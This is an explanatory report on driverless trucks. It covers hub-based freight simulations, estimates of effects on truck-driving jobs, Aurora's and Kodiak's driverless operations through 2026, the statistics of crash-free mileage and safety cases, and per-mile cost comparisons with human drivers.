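Each driverless truck averaged about 16,000 miles in the four weeks, so a small fleet running day and night can replace a lot of human driving.

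These percentages do not apply to freight in general. Ryder chose orders that were strong candidates for automation, and the researchers then selected those with the most wasteful return trips. In the Southeast, the 494 orders made up 24 percent of the total but 53 percent of the empty miles. A carrier that already finds freight for the return trip has less to gain.

Lee and colleagues also assumed the cost per mile. They calculated costs from distance, with a discount for driverless miles and an allowance for empty local miles, so the savings exclude the cost of building and staffing hubs. Ryder, which might run such hubs, helped fund both studies with a gift.

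In the national study, raising the time for each handover from 30 minutes to as much as two hours reduced the savings only modestly, because the model sent fewer loads through the hubs and kept the most profitable ones. With 50 hubs instead of 100, the network still cost at least 19.7 percent less than the existing operation. Planning each state separately reduced the savings more, to between 13 and 21 percent, because a truck that crossed a state line had to return before taking another load.

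### Operator-hours and new local jobs

Ryder's orders come from one company. To estimate the effect on long-haul trucking as a whole, Aniruddh Mohan of Carnegie Mellon University and Parth Vaishnav of the University of Michigan used the 2017 federal Commodity Flow Survey, which samples shipments from about 60,000 businesses. They measured operator-hours, the time drivers spend on a trip, rather than jobs because many truckers work independently, according to Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022).

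Mohan and Vaishnav used Google Maps to estimate the routes of nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles. They classed stretches with average speeds of at least 50 miles an hour as highway and the rest as urban or suburban. Then they calculated the hours a driver would need, with a 10-hour rest after every 11 hours of driving, and weighted the sample to represent all such shipments.

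Required rests count as highway operator-hours, which slightly raises the highway share of long trips. For example, if a trip takes 20 hours of highway driving, one hour of local driving and one 10-hour rest, the highway share is 30 of 31 hours, or 97 percent. Without the rest, it would be 20 of 21 hours, or 95 percent.

The share of hours that driverless trucks could take over depends heavily on where and when they can run. DBusiness' *Study* lists four cases that Mohan and Vaishnav examined: southern states only, the whole country from April to September, trips of more than 500 miles, and the whole country all year.

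| Where and when driverless trucks run | Share of long-haul operator-hours affected |
|---|---|
| Southern, sunny states | About 10% |
| Whole country, April to September | About half |
| Whole country, all year | Up to 94% |

Vaishnav told the University of Michigan that the effects on jobs might not come all at once. Developers have mostly tested in the Sun Belt because their systems may not work in rough weather, so much of the effect on jobs depends on progress in handling rain, ice and snow.

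According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Self-driving semis may revolutionize trucking while eliminating hundreds of thousands of jobs*, the 94 percent case could affect as many as 500,000 jobs. That is far more than Viscelli's 294,000, although both estimates used a 150-mile threshold and a transfer-hub model. Mohan and Vaishnav included private-fleet shipments and did not limit their count to large carriers or simple freight. Their top figure is closer to the number of jobs the technology could affect if hubs worked for every long-distance load, while Viscelli estimated which businesses would find automation worthwhile.

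In both studies, people still do the local driving, and developers have argued that this work would make up for the lost highway jobs. In 2018, according to SCDigest, Uber projected that with a million self-driving trucks on the highways, nearly a million jobs would shift from long-haul to local driving. Uber also expected cheaper transport to lead people to buy more goods, adding about 400,000 driving jobs. The projected shift is implausibly large, because even the highest estimates put the number of long-haul drivers at around half a million.

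Mohan and Vaishnav concluded that short-haul work was unlikely to replace the lost hours. In the Ryder loads, human driving per load fell from 442 miles to 89, so the network would have to carry about five times as much freight to restore the original mileage. Even if each local mile took twice as long as a highway mile, it would need about two and a half times as much freight to restore the original hours. Torc cites a forecast that truck tonnage will grow 24 percent, from 11.27 billion tons in 2024 to 13.99 billion in 2035. That growth could support many local drivers, but most of it would probably happen with or without hubs.

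Viscelli was more optimistic about the number of jobs than about their quality. He projected more than 100,000 jobs moving trailers to and from hubs, and many more in home delivery as online shopping grew. But he expected hub drivers to work under conditions like those at seaports, where drivers earned about $29,000 to $35,000 a year and often waited for hours without pay. A long-haul driver who switched to such work could lose a third of their income.

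Some long-haul drivers may not want to move to short-haul work. Mohan and Vaishnav found this reluctance in interviews with five truckers, two people from automated-trucking startups, a logistics operator and a union representative. The sample is too small to show how common the reluctance is, but the finding casts doubt on models that assume long-haul drivers will take local jobs.

### Delivery without hubs

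All these estimates would change if driverless trucks could go directly from one customer to another. Many warehouses and factories are within a few miles of an interstate, on industrial roads with few pedestrians and little parking. Viscelli thought trucks might manage such roads well before city centers. Robotaxis such as Waymo's now drive on city streets with nobody at the wheel, although in 2018 automated local driving was expected to be decades away. Tractor-trailers remain harder to automate on those streets because they need more room to turn and stop.

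Direct delivery would remove most of the local work that hubs create. If a truck could drive an entire route itself, it would also take over the urban hours that Mohan and Vaishnav left to people, so the share of driving at risk on that route would approach 100 percent. Viscelli expected this arrangement to eliminate more jobs than any other he considered. It could also affect private-fleet and port drivers, whose trips include too much local driving for hubs to be worthwhile.

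It would save more money as well. The average Ryder load would travel 221 miles instead of 277. If a driverless truck could make that trip at $1.50 a mile and still ran empty for a third of its total distance, the cost would be:

221 ÷ (2/3) × $1.50 = about $500.

That compares with $645 through the hubs and $885 in Ryder's existing operation. A saving that large would make shorter trips worth automating, including many below the 150-mile and 201-mile thresholds, since there would be no handovers to pay for.

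Someone would still have to open the trailer doors, inspect the truck and couple the next trailer. A large distribution center has staff who could do this work, but a small shop or a building site usually does not. Direct delivery would therefore probably spread first among big shippers that send many loads between the same places, and drivers who serve small customers would be affected later, if at all.

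Companies might also rearrange their supply chains around the new trucks. Walmart spaced its distribution centers to suit drivers who had to be back within a day. If trucks no longer had to stop for drivers to rest, Viscelli expected the company to build fewer centers, farther apart, to reduce its inventory costs. More of its freight would then travel long distances, but the company would not add long-haul drivers.

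## Driverless operation: what the trucks have done on public roads

By June 2026, trucks running Aurora Innovation's software had covered about 440,000 miles on public roads in what the company calls driverless operation. A person sat behind the wheel for nearly all of those miles. Aurora calls this person an observer and says the software did all the driving. How much this record shows about the software depends on what the observer was there to do and how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

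### Who is in the cab

A truck driving itself on a highway may have a working driver, an observer or nobody aboard, and these cases look much the same from the next lane.

| Arrangement | Person in the cab | Who deals with a hazard that the software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | A trained driver who watches the road throughout | The driver |
| Run with an observer | Someone who has no driving duties | Officially nobody, though an observer in the driver's seat might step in |
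| Empty cab | Nobody | Nobody |

A crash-free trip with a safety driver aboard is weak evidence that the truck can drive safely on its own, because the driver may have prevented a crash. To learn much from the trip, engineers have to record every time the driver took over and work out what would have happened otherwise. Every mile driven with an empty cab tests the complete system, including its response to a blown tire or a failed sensor.

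Any of these arrangements can include remote assistance. Aurora's remote staff can advise a truck but not steer it. Aurora's rival Kodiak announced in 2025 that it would use technology from the German company Vay, which lets a person in an office drive a truck at low speed when it gets stuck. An empty cab therefore doesn't prove that a truck drove without human help. Judging that also requires knowing how often the truck needed help and whether it could stop safely if the connection failed.

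### Demonstrations from 2016 to 2023

In October 2016, Otto's truck carried its load of beer about 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado. A professional driver handled the local roads, then sat in the back while the software drove on the highway. Police cars escorted the truck. The trip showed that software could keep a heavy truck in its lane and at a safe distance for a couple of hours, but not that the truck could do without a driver, since the driver could have returned to the wheel at any time. Uber closed its truck program in 2018.

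In June 2019, a Starsky Robotics truck traveled 9.4 miles on Florida's Turnpike with nobody aboard. Starsky's design relied on remote drivers for the parts of a trip that the software could not handle, so some of the driving moved to an office. The run was too short to test the truck in many difficult situations. Starsky shut down in 2020.

TuSimple came closer to a real freight trip. In December 2021, its truck drove about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix at night, on city streets as well as the highway, with nobody aboard or steering remotely. But the company sent another vehicle ahead to check the road, and police followed the truck. Four months later, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver aboard swerved across Interstate 10 and hit a concrete barrier because the software had carried out an outdated steering command. Such a fault can stay hidden through many trips if only an unusual sequence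 of events triggers it. TuSimple left the US market in 2023.

In July 2023, Waymo put its truck program aside to concentrate on robotaxis. It had tested trucks with drivers aboard but had not started a driverless freight service. The decision is weak evidence about whether trucks can drive themselves, since Waymo already had taxis carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel and chose to assign its engineers to that service. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, writes that many startups in the field failed in the early 2020s and sees the first signs of recovery only in 2026.

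None of these companies hauled freight regularly on public highways without a driver. A regular freight service has to work every week at times that suit the customer, not just once on a day and road that the company picks for a demonstration.

### Aurora's launch and the return of the observer

Aurora started a driverless trucking service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Its first customers were Uber Freight and the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines. FreightWaves' *Aurora goes driverless with partners Uber Freight, Hirschbach* reported that the company had covered 1,200 miles without a driver in the cab, after more than three million supervised miles.

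In May 2025, after a short period with the driver's seat empty, Aurora put an observer in it at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso*. PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora agreed but maintained that its trucks could drive safely without anyone in the seat. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, has said that having such people on board is a matter of optics and has no bearing on the company's progress, according to TechYes' *Aurora driverless truck triple routes texas* (2026).

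If the observers never drove, Aurora's runs meet the definition of driverless, because nobody aboard was responsible for driving. But describing PACCAR's request as a matter of optics understates the company's concern. Without a driver to handle a failure, safety depends on the truck's brakes, steering and power supply as well as on Aurora's software, so a manufacturer that is unsure of its prototype parts has a practical reason to want a person within reach of the controls.

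An observer in the cab can also make the safety record less informative, because a person who sees a collision coming may brake even if the job doesn't include driving. A total of collision-free miles doesn't show whether this ever happened, but a log of every time an observer touched the controls would. If it never happened, the miles are almost as informative as miles with an empty cab.

Few of Aurora's early miles escape this doubt. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Aurora Begins Nighttime Autonomous Operations* put the total at just over 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2025, some weeks after the observer had returned. Even if all of those miles had been unobserved, they would make up only a small part of the total a year later:

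20,000 ÷ 440,000 = 4.5 percent.

A self-driving truck saves no labor while an observer rides along. A spokesperson told Overdrive (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*) that trucks on Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, about 1,000 miles, would follow the federal limits on drivers' hours while an observer was aboard. A solo driver cannot legally finish that route in one shift. An automated truck's main advantage there is that it could make the trip without a long stop, but with a single observer it has to stop too.

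### Routes, nights and weather

Aurora extended its service with each new software release. The first release covered the original Dallas–Houston route by day, and the second added night driving in July 2025. The third allowed trips of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, and the fourth extended the service to Phoenix.

| Date or report | Total driverless miles | Fleet and routes |
|---|---|---|
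| Launch, spring 2025 | 1,200 | Dallas–Houston, by day |
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 | Three trucks |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | Five trucks, with El Paso added |
| Early 2026 | 250,000 | Ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona |
| Results published May 6, 2026 | 370,000 | Smaller fleet than in December 2025 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | Last months before the second-generation trucks |

The October mileage is in FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, and the 250,000-mile figure is in *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*. Paxton gives the June total.

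Aurora drove about 20,000 miles a month between the end of June and late October 2025, and twice as many over the following eight months:

(440,000 − 100,000) ÷ 8 = 42,500 miles a month.

Most of that increase came by early 2026, and the monthly distance then stayed about the same until June because Aurora had reduced its fleet. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*, Aurora had 10 trucks operating in December 2025 but cut the number early in 2026 so it could use its capacity to validate new routes and prepare for new hardware. In the first half of 2026, the service covered more territory but did not haul much more freight.

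A single truck can do far more than these averages suggest. AllMind AI's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* records that Aurora's busiest truck drove nearly 18,000 miles in one month:

18,000 ÷ 30 = 600 miles a day.

In one good month, the truck drove the equivalent of two and a half one-way trips between Dallas and Houston every day. Its total for the month was almost as far as Aurora's entire fleet averaged per month that summer and fall. The fleet average is a better guide to how heavily Aurora usually ran its trucks.

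The number of routes can also overstate a company's progress. A company can count Fort Worth to El Paso and Fort Worth to Phoenix as two routes, even though they share much of the same highway. Even a return trip takes extra work, because the opposite side of a highway has its own ramps, signs and construction zones. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had not finished validating the drive back from El Paso when it opened service there.

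Most of Aurora's first 100,000 driverless miles were probably driven in fair weather, because in October 2025 the company still planned to complete its validation for rain and high wind the following January. By early 2026 the service included driving in fog. All ten routes were in the Sun Belt, where snow and ice are rare. Aurora's network is therefore much closer to Mohan and Vaishnav's southern-states case, in which automation affected about 10 percent of long-haul operator-hours, than to year-round nationwide service.

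Aurora also reports that every load arrived on time. This is useful to customers, but it is less impressive if Aurora can choose which loads to accept and keep trucks parked when bad weather is forecast. The share of requested trips it completed would be a stricter measure.

### The second-generation trucks

On July 22, 2026, Aurora launched trucks that do not need a person in the cab. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* describes them as International LT tractors that the engineering company Roush Industries fits with Aurora's equipment. Roush also adds backup systems that can take over when a primary system fails. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the trucks launched with no one behind the wheel and that Aurora planned to use them across its ten routes.

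These trucks can provide the evidence that the earlier ones could not, because nobody is there to step in. The 440,000 miles predate these trucks, which have a different chassis and new sensors, so that record applies to them only in part.

One of the new sensors is a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It can detect objects 1,000 meters away, twice as far as the previous version. At 65 miles an hour, or about 29 meters a second, a truck has:

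1,000 ÷ 29 = about 34 seconds

before it reaches an object at that range, up from about 17. The extra time lets the truck change lanes early instead of braking hard. Seeing an object does not guarantee that the software will recognize it correctly, but heavy trucks stop slowly and benefit from any additional warning.

Aurora designed the new hardware to last a million miles, but that durability cannot yet be confirmed by road use. The company's whole fleet had driven less than half that distance without a driver by June, and even a truck that drove 18,000 miles every month would take more than four and a half years to reach a million.

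Trade reports from the fall describe the trucks in ordinary traffic. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, wrote that on a crowded Interstate 45, one Aurora truck let several cars in from an on-ramp while another changed lanes to make room for a truck stopped on the shoulder. The trucks cannot honk on their own. Letting cars merge and moving over for a stopped truck are routine for a human driver, but they require the software to predict what other people will do. Earlier demonstrations on quiet roads tested this much less.

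### The target of 200 trucks

In February 2026, Aurora set a target of over 200 driverless trucks in its fleet by year-end and promised trucks without observers in the second quarter, according to the Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora triples driverless network to 10 routes* (2026). The trucks without observers arrived three weeks into the third quarter. At the end of July, Aurora still expected to have a couple hundred trucks by year-end, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*.

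The company has met a smaller target before. In late 2025, Urmson told analysts that Aurora expected to reach 10 driverless trucks by the end of that year, as Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reported, and the company did have 10 in December. Going from 10 to 200 is mostly a manufacturing problem, and Roush was due to deliver 20 trucks a week only by the end of 2026. If deliveries rose steadily from zero at the July launch to 20 a week 23 weeks later, they would total:

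23 × (0 + 20) ÷ 2 = 230 trucks.

That leaves a margin of 30 trucks, or a week and a half of production at full speed. The target was feasible on this schedule, but a short delay at the factory would be enough to miss it. A truck that Roush delivers in late December might also not start driverless work until January.

FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 20 a week, by year-end. That does not mean 1,000 trucks would be on the road by then. Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, but Aurora does not plan to start selling trucks to customers until 2027.

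### Kodiak in the oilfields and on the highway

Kodiak has run trucks with nobody aboard since before Aurora's launch, but in a much simpler setting. Its trucks carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Drilling companies use the sand in fracking. By the third quarter of 2025, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, Atlas had 10 of these trucks and had committed to 100. They had logged 5,200 hours of paid driverless work:

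5,200 ÷ 10 = 520 hours per truck, or about 22 days of nonstop driving.

Most of this hauling takes place on private dirt roads between sand facilities and wells. Trucks travel slowly there and meet few other vehicles, but dust and rough ground are hard on sensors. Because most of the roads are private, these hours do not count as driverless operation in the sense used for Aurora's trucks. They do show that a customer will keep paying for trucks with no one in the cab, and that the trucks can withstand oilfield conditions.

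Kodiak has not yet started its driverless highway service. Its trucks drive the same Dallas–Houston corridor as Aurora's, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak's trucks were completing the trip without the safety observer taking control. Both companies use the word "observer", but Kodiak's observer, unlike Aurora's, is expected to take over when necessary, so Kodiak's runs are supervised tests.

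Kodiak plans to remove that person by the end of 2026. In *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (Hays, 2026), its chief executive, Don Burnette, spoke of putting the first unsupervised vehicle on the road at the end of the year. On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as nearing its driverless highway debut, so it had no driverless highway record at that point. If Kodiak keeps to its schedule, it will start with very few trucks.

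Orders for driverless trucks have come sooner than driverless operations. In October, Guthrie (2026) reported an order from DTL Transport in *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*. The order shows that a carrier expects the trucks to be useful, but it does not add to the miles they have driven without a driver.

### Volvo and other developers

Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the fall of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Volvo had been hauling freight there for the logistics firm DHL since late 2024, in trucks with Aurora's self-driving system and a safety driver aboard. The new service may still use safety drivers. Volvo builds its own trucks and can install backup brakes and steering at the factory, so it does not need another company to convert finished vehicles.

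| Developer | Where things stood in late 2026 | Person in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Second-generation trucks in service since July | None needed |
| Kodiak, oilfields | Paid hauling, mostly on private roads | None |
| Kodiak, highway | Launch planned by the end of the year | Safety observer who can take control |
| Volvo | New Texas service since the fall | Safety driver on the DHL runs that began in 2024 |
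| PlusAI | Factory-built trucks planned for commercial use in 2027 | Not yet in driverless commercial use |
| Torc | Commercial launch planned for 2027 | Safety driver during tests |

In 2021, years before Aurora's launch, Gatik began running box trucks without a driver on a seven-mile loop between two Walmart sites in Bentonville, Arkansas. A truck that repeats one short route has to handle only a few intersections, and its developer can study each of them closely. The trucks did regular commercial work on public streets, but they were smaller than tractor-trailers and made no long highway trips.

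In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The permits are for testing, so they don't yet add to the record of driverless operation.

### What "zero attributed collisions" leaves out

The Machine Herald's *Aurora Innovation Surpasses 370,000 Driverless Miles* (2026), an AI-written account of the company's first-quarter results, reports that Aurora claims zero attributed collisions, meaning none caused by the automated system. A crash in which a car runs into the back of an Aurora truck that is driving normally would not count. The article about the 250,000-mile mark uses the broader phrase "incident-free", which would also rule out crashes caused by other people.

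It makes sense to separate collisions attributed to the automated driving software from other collisions, because the software is clearly not to blame for some of them. In May 2022, for example, another truck forced a Waymo test truck off Interstate 45 in Texas and injured the test driver. But fault is often less clear. If an automated truck brakes sharply for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, the police may blame the car's driver for following too closely, although an experienced trucker would have driven over the bag and avoided the collision. A developer that counts only collisions attributed to its software could miss a pattern of such crashes.

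Federal crash reports provide partial evidence about safety. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, regardless of fault. The published reports include supervised tests, so readers have to separate crashes with a safety driver from those with an observer or an empty cab. Companies can withhold parts of their descriptions as confidential. The agency does not collect the matching mileage, so a system may have many reports because it is dangerous or because it drives a lot.

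Dividing the number of collisions in these reports by Aurora's mileage would give a rate that does not depend on the company's judgment of fault. Minor scrapes would still complicate a comparison with human drivers, who often settle them without calling the police.

### How much 440,000 miles can prove

Even a perfect record over 440,000 miles is compatible with a fairly high crash rate. Assume that Aurora had no attributed collisions over the whole distance and that such collisions happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per million miles. The chance of seeing none in *m* million miles is:

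P = e^(−λm)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still occur 5 percent of the time. Setting P to 0.05 and *m* to 0.44 gives:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.44 = 3.0 ÷ 0.44 = about 6.8 collisions per million miles.

Any higher rate would have made the clean record unlikely. Lower rates, including rates well above those of human drivers, remain possible.

Human-driven large trucks were in roughly 520,000 police-reported crashes in 2021, over about 327 billion miles, according to federal statistics. About 115,000 of the crashes caused injuries, and about 5,700 large trucks were in fatal crashes. The table uses these figures to estimate how many crashes an average fleet would have, and how far an automated fleet would have to drive without a crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was lower.

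| Type of crash | Rate for human-driven trucks, per million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 million |
| With injuries | 0.35 | 0.15 | 8.6 million |
| Fatal | 0.017 | 0.008 | 172 million |

Aurora's upper bound of 6.8 per million miles is more than four times the human rate for police-reported crashes. An average human fleet would have had about a 50 percent chance (e^−0.7) of covering the same distance without such a crash. Aurora counts only collisions that its own system caused, so a fairer comparison would also exclude crashes that other road users caused from the human rate. If human truckers cause half of their crashes, their rate falls to 0.8 per million miles, and their chance of covering the distance without causing one rises to about 70 percent. Aurora's record is therefore consistent with its trucks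 being safer than human-driven ones, but also with their being about as safe.

The human figures come from every kind of road and include trucks much smaller than a tractor-trailer. Interstates are safer per mile than city streets, and Aurora began in good weather, so human drivers on the same trips would probably have had fewer crashes than the table shows. The lower the human crash rate, the more crash-free miles Aurora needs to show that its trucks are safer. If the right figure for police-reported crashes were 0.8 per million miles instead of 1.6, Aurora would need 3.7 million miles without such a crash instead of 1.9 million.

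Fatal crashes are so rare that driverless trucks have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer of them than human drivers. The 172 million miles required in the table are about 390 times what Aurora had driven by June 2026. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 273 million miles, even if the trucks were much safer than human drivers. If automated trucks had 20 percent fewer fatal crashes than human-driven ones, researchers would need several billion miles to distinguish the difference from luck.

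A larger fleet would provide an answer on ordinary crashes quickly. If 200 trucks each drove 18,000 miles a month, like Aurora's busiest truck in 2025, they would cover:

200 × 18,000 = 3.6 million miles a month.

The 200 trucks would pass 1.9 million miles in about 16 days and 172 million in four years. At a slower 8,000 miles a month per truck, they would take about five weeks to reach 1.9 million and nine years to reach 172 million. Aurora could therefore have good evidence on common collisions by 2027, but it would still lack good evidence on deaths into the 2030s unless the fleet grew well beyond 200 or several developers pooled their data.

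All of this assumes that the miles come from one system. A new software release can fix old faults and introduce new ones, and Aurora has also changed the truck, the sensors and whether an observer is on board. Strictly, the count should start again after each major change. But much of the software carries over, so the earlier miles are still useful evidence. Adding up all the miles as if nothing had changed would overstate that evidence.

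### Safety cases

Developers correctly respond that they have evidence besides crash counts. Requiring 172 million miles of driving before launch would keep any company from launching. Engineers can also learn from near misses, from supervised drives in which the driver took over, and from simulations of hazards that are rare on real roads. They can cut the power to a sensor on a test track and see whether the truck stops safely. These tests can reveal a fault like TuSimple's before it causes a crash.

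A safety case is a structured argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this truck is acceptably safe to drive on this route without a person", into many smaller claims and supports each one with tests or analysis. One smaller claim might be that the truck can reach the shoulder after losing its main brakes. Aurora closed the safety case for its second-generation trucks before their launch, meaning it judged that every required claim had enough support. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the trucks had met the company's internal safety requirements.

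Kodiak AI (2026) reported in September that the safety case for its highway service was 93 percent ready. That figure measures progress toward finishing the case, not the probability that the truck is safe. The last few claims may be the hardest to support.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes both the requirements and the argument. If it overlooks a hazard, the document has no visible gap, because nobody wrote a claim about that hazard. Outside reviewers can look for such omissions if the company gives them the full case and its test results, including the failures. Otherwise, the public has to rely mainly on mileage and crash reports. For trucks with nobody in the cab, these began to accumulate in any quantity only in July 2026.

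## Adoption: costs, hours and law

A carrier that replaces a driver with Aurora's software no longer pays about $1.03 a mile in wages and benefits, but pays Aurora about $0.85. The 18-cent difference has to cover extra equipment, help on the road, and anyone who takes over the driver's other work. The carrier also needs an insurer, enough freight to keep the truck busy, and permission from every state on the route.

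### What a truck-mile costs

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organization, asks carriers each year what they spend. The average for 2025 was a record $2.336 a mile, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026).

| Cost | Per mile, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | $0.818 | 35% |
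| Driver benefits | $0.210 | 9% |
| Fuel | $0.482 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | 5% |
| Tires | $0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls | $0.043 | 2% |
| Special permits | $0.008 | Under 1% |
| Total | $2.336 | 100% |

Wages and benefits add up to $1.028, or 44 percent of the total. The average truck covered 85,991 miles, so its driver or drivers cost:

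85,991 × $1.028 = about $88,400 a year.

Some carriers could save much less by automating. Truckload carriers with 101 to 250 trucks paid wages of 72.5 cents a mile, compared with 95.3 cents at specialized carriers of the same size, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25*. With average benefits, a driver at one of those truckload carriers costs 93.5 cents a mile, 8.5 cents more than Aurora's software. Truckload freight is also the best suited to automated trucks.

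### Aurora's two prices

Aurora has two ways of charging for its technology. Under Transportation as a Service, it controls and insures the trucks, holds the operating permits, and charges customers to haul their freight. Under Driver as a Service, which it plans to start in 2027, the carrier buys and manages the trucks and pays a subscription for the driving system. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on Aurora's second-quarter results, gives the company's revenue targets as over $2 a mile for hauling freight and over $0.85 a mile for the subscription.

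Machine Herald (2026) earlier reported a haulage price of $1.50 to $2.00 a mile plus a fuel surcharge. If the surcharge covered the average fuel cost of 48 cents a mile, the customer would pay $1.98 to $2.48 a mile, so the two reports are roughly consistent.

These haulage prices are close to what an ordinary carrier spends, but they don't show that Aurora can haul freight that cheaply. Aurora (2026) reported revenue of $2 million and direct costs of $7 million for the second quarter of 2026, excluding research and administration, so for now it is hauling freight at a loss. Some of the trucks still had a safety driver aboard. A larger fleet would spread the fixed part of these costs over more miles.

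### One 600-mile trip

Trucking Dive reported Aurora's view that its 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso is hard to staff and hard for a driver to finish in a single day. The comparison below uses a trip of that length and rests on these assumptions:

- A carrier owns both trucks. Each hauls a load 600 miles between two warehouses, then runs 100 miles empty to its next load.
- Ordinary costs match ATRI's national averages, and both trucks pay the same for insurance.
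- Aurora charges exactly $0.85 for every mile, loaded or empty, and includes remote support.
- The automated truck's extra equipment costs $50,000 and lasts a million miles, which adds 5 cents a mile.

The $50,000 is a guess, because Aurora has said only that its new hardware costs less than half as much as the old. Jungblut, Grube and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Connected Driving*, put the price of a camera at about $500, a radar at $3,000 and a lidar at $1,000. Ten cameras, six radars and four lidars would cost $27,000 at those prices, leaving $23,000 of the $50,000 for the computer and the backup brakes and steering.

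| Cost per mile | Human driver | Automated truck |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.028 | $0 |
| Driving system and remote support | $0 | $0.850 |
| Extra equipment | $0 | $0.050 |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | $0.106 |
| Everything else | $1.202 | $1.202 |
| Total | $2.336 | $2.208 |
| Cost of the trip (700 miles) | $1,635 | $1,546 |

The automated truck saves $90, or 5.5 percent. That assumes it can drive from one warehouse to the other. If it can only travel between transfer hubs, a local driver has to move the trailer at each end. Suppose each of them spends two hours on the job and drives 40 extra miles, including the return. At ATRI's average driver cost and 40 miles an hour, their time costs $41 an hour, and running the local truck costs another $1.308 a mile:

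2 × (2 × $41 + 40 × $1.308) = $269.

The trip then costs $1,814, or $179 more than with one driver all the way. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Automated truck compared with human driver |
|---|---|
| None | $90 cheaper |
| Driver earns the 72.5-cent truckload wage | $25 cheaper |
| Remote support costs another 5 cents a mile | $55 cheaper |
| Automated truck's insurance premium doubles | $15 cheaper |
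| Extra equipment costs $200,000 | $15 more expensive |
| Truck payments per mile fall by half | $189 cheaper |
| Automated truck runs 100 more empty miles | $131 more expensive |
| Local driver needed at each end | $179 more expensive |

The need for local drivers determines whether a trip through hubs costs more than an ordinary one, provided both trucks run about the same number of empty miles. Even if truck payments per mile also fell by half, the trip through hubs would cost $80 more. Without that drop in truck payments, Aurora would have to cut its subscription to about 59 cents a mile for the two trips to cost the same.

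An extra 41 empty miles would cancel the automated truck's $90 advantage, and a company with only a few routes may struggle to find a return load. The Ryder simulations found large savings even with hubs, but the human drivers in them returned without a load, and the simulations assumed that driverless miles were 25 to 40 percent cheaper. At Aurora's price, driverless miles are 5.5 percent cheaper in this example.

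Aurora's plans fit this arithmetic. It told analysts that its new fleet would prioritize direct delivery to and from customers' sites. Its trucks already carry sand for Detmar Logistics from a mine in Monahans, Texas, along Interstate 20 to a site in Midland with nobody behind the wheel. A truck that runs day and night will eventually need to refuel, even if a 600-mile trip may not require a stop. Aurora has begun supervised tests of refueling, in which truck-stop staff fill the tank, and of weigh stations.

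### Insurance and lawsuits

The premium is only part of what crashes cost a carrier. In ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in premiums, 5.4 cents for losses they covered themselves and 3.6 cents for litigation:

7.6 + 5.4 + 3.6 = 16.6 cents a mile.

If automation halved all three, the 700-mile trip would cost about $58 less. Insurers may be slow to offer such a discount because commercial vehicle insurance has lost money in nine of the past ten years and automated trucks do not yet have much of a crash record to base a price on. ATRI also found that plaintiffs demand more from large fleets because those companies have more money. After a crash involving an automated truck, plaintiffs could sue the developer and the truck maker as well as the carrier, so a subscription contract has to specify who pays.

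### Hours of service

Federal hours-of-service rules allow truck drivers to drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, all within 14 hours of starting work. Drivers must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. They may not drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days, or 60 hours in seven days if their carrier doesn't operate every day. Taking 34 consecutive hours off resets the 60- or 70-hour count.

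The 600-mile trip takes almost 11 hours at 55 miles an hour. Adding the break and an hour for inspections and paperwork brings the shift to about 12.5 hours. A driver who makes five such trips, rests for 10 hours between them and then takes 34 hours off needs:

5 × 12.5 + 4 × 10 + 34 = 136.5 hours.

An automated truck that spent three hours between trips on loading, fueling and inspection could start a new trip every 14 hours. It would make almost ten trips in the same time, nearly twice as many.

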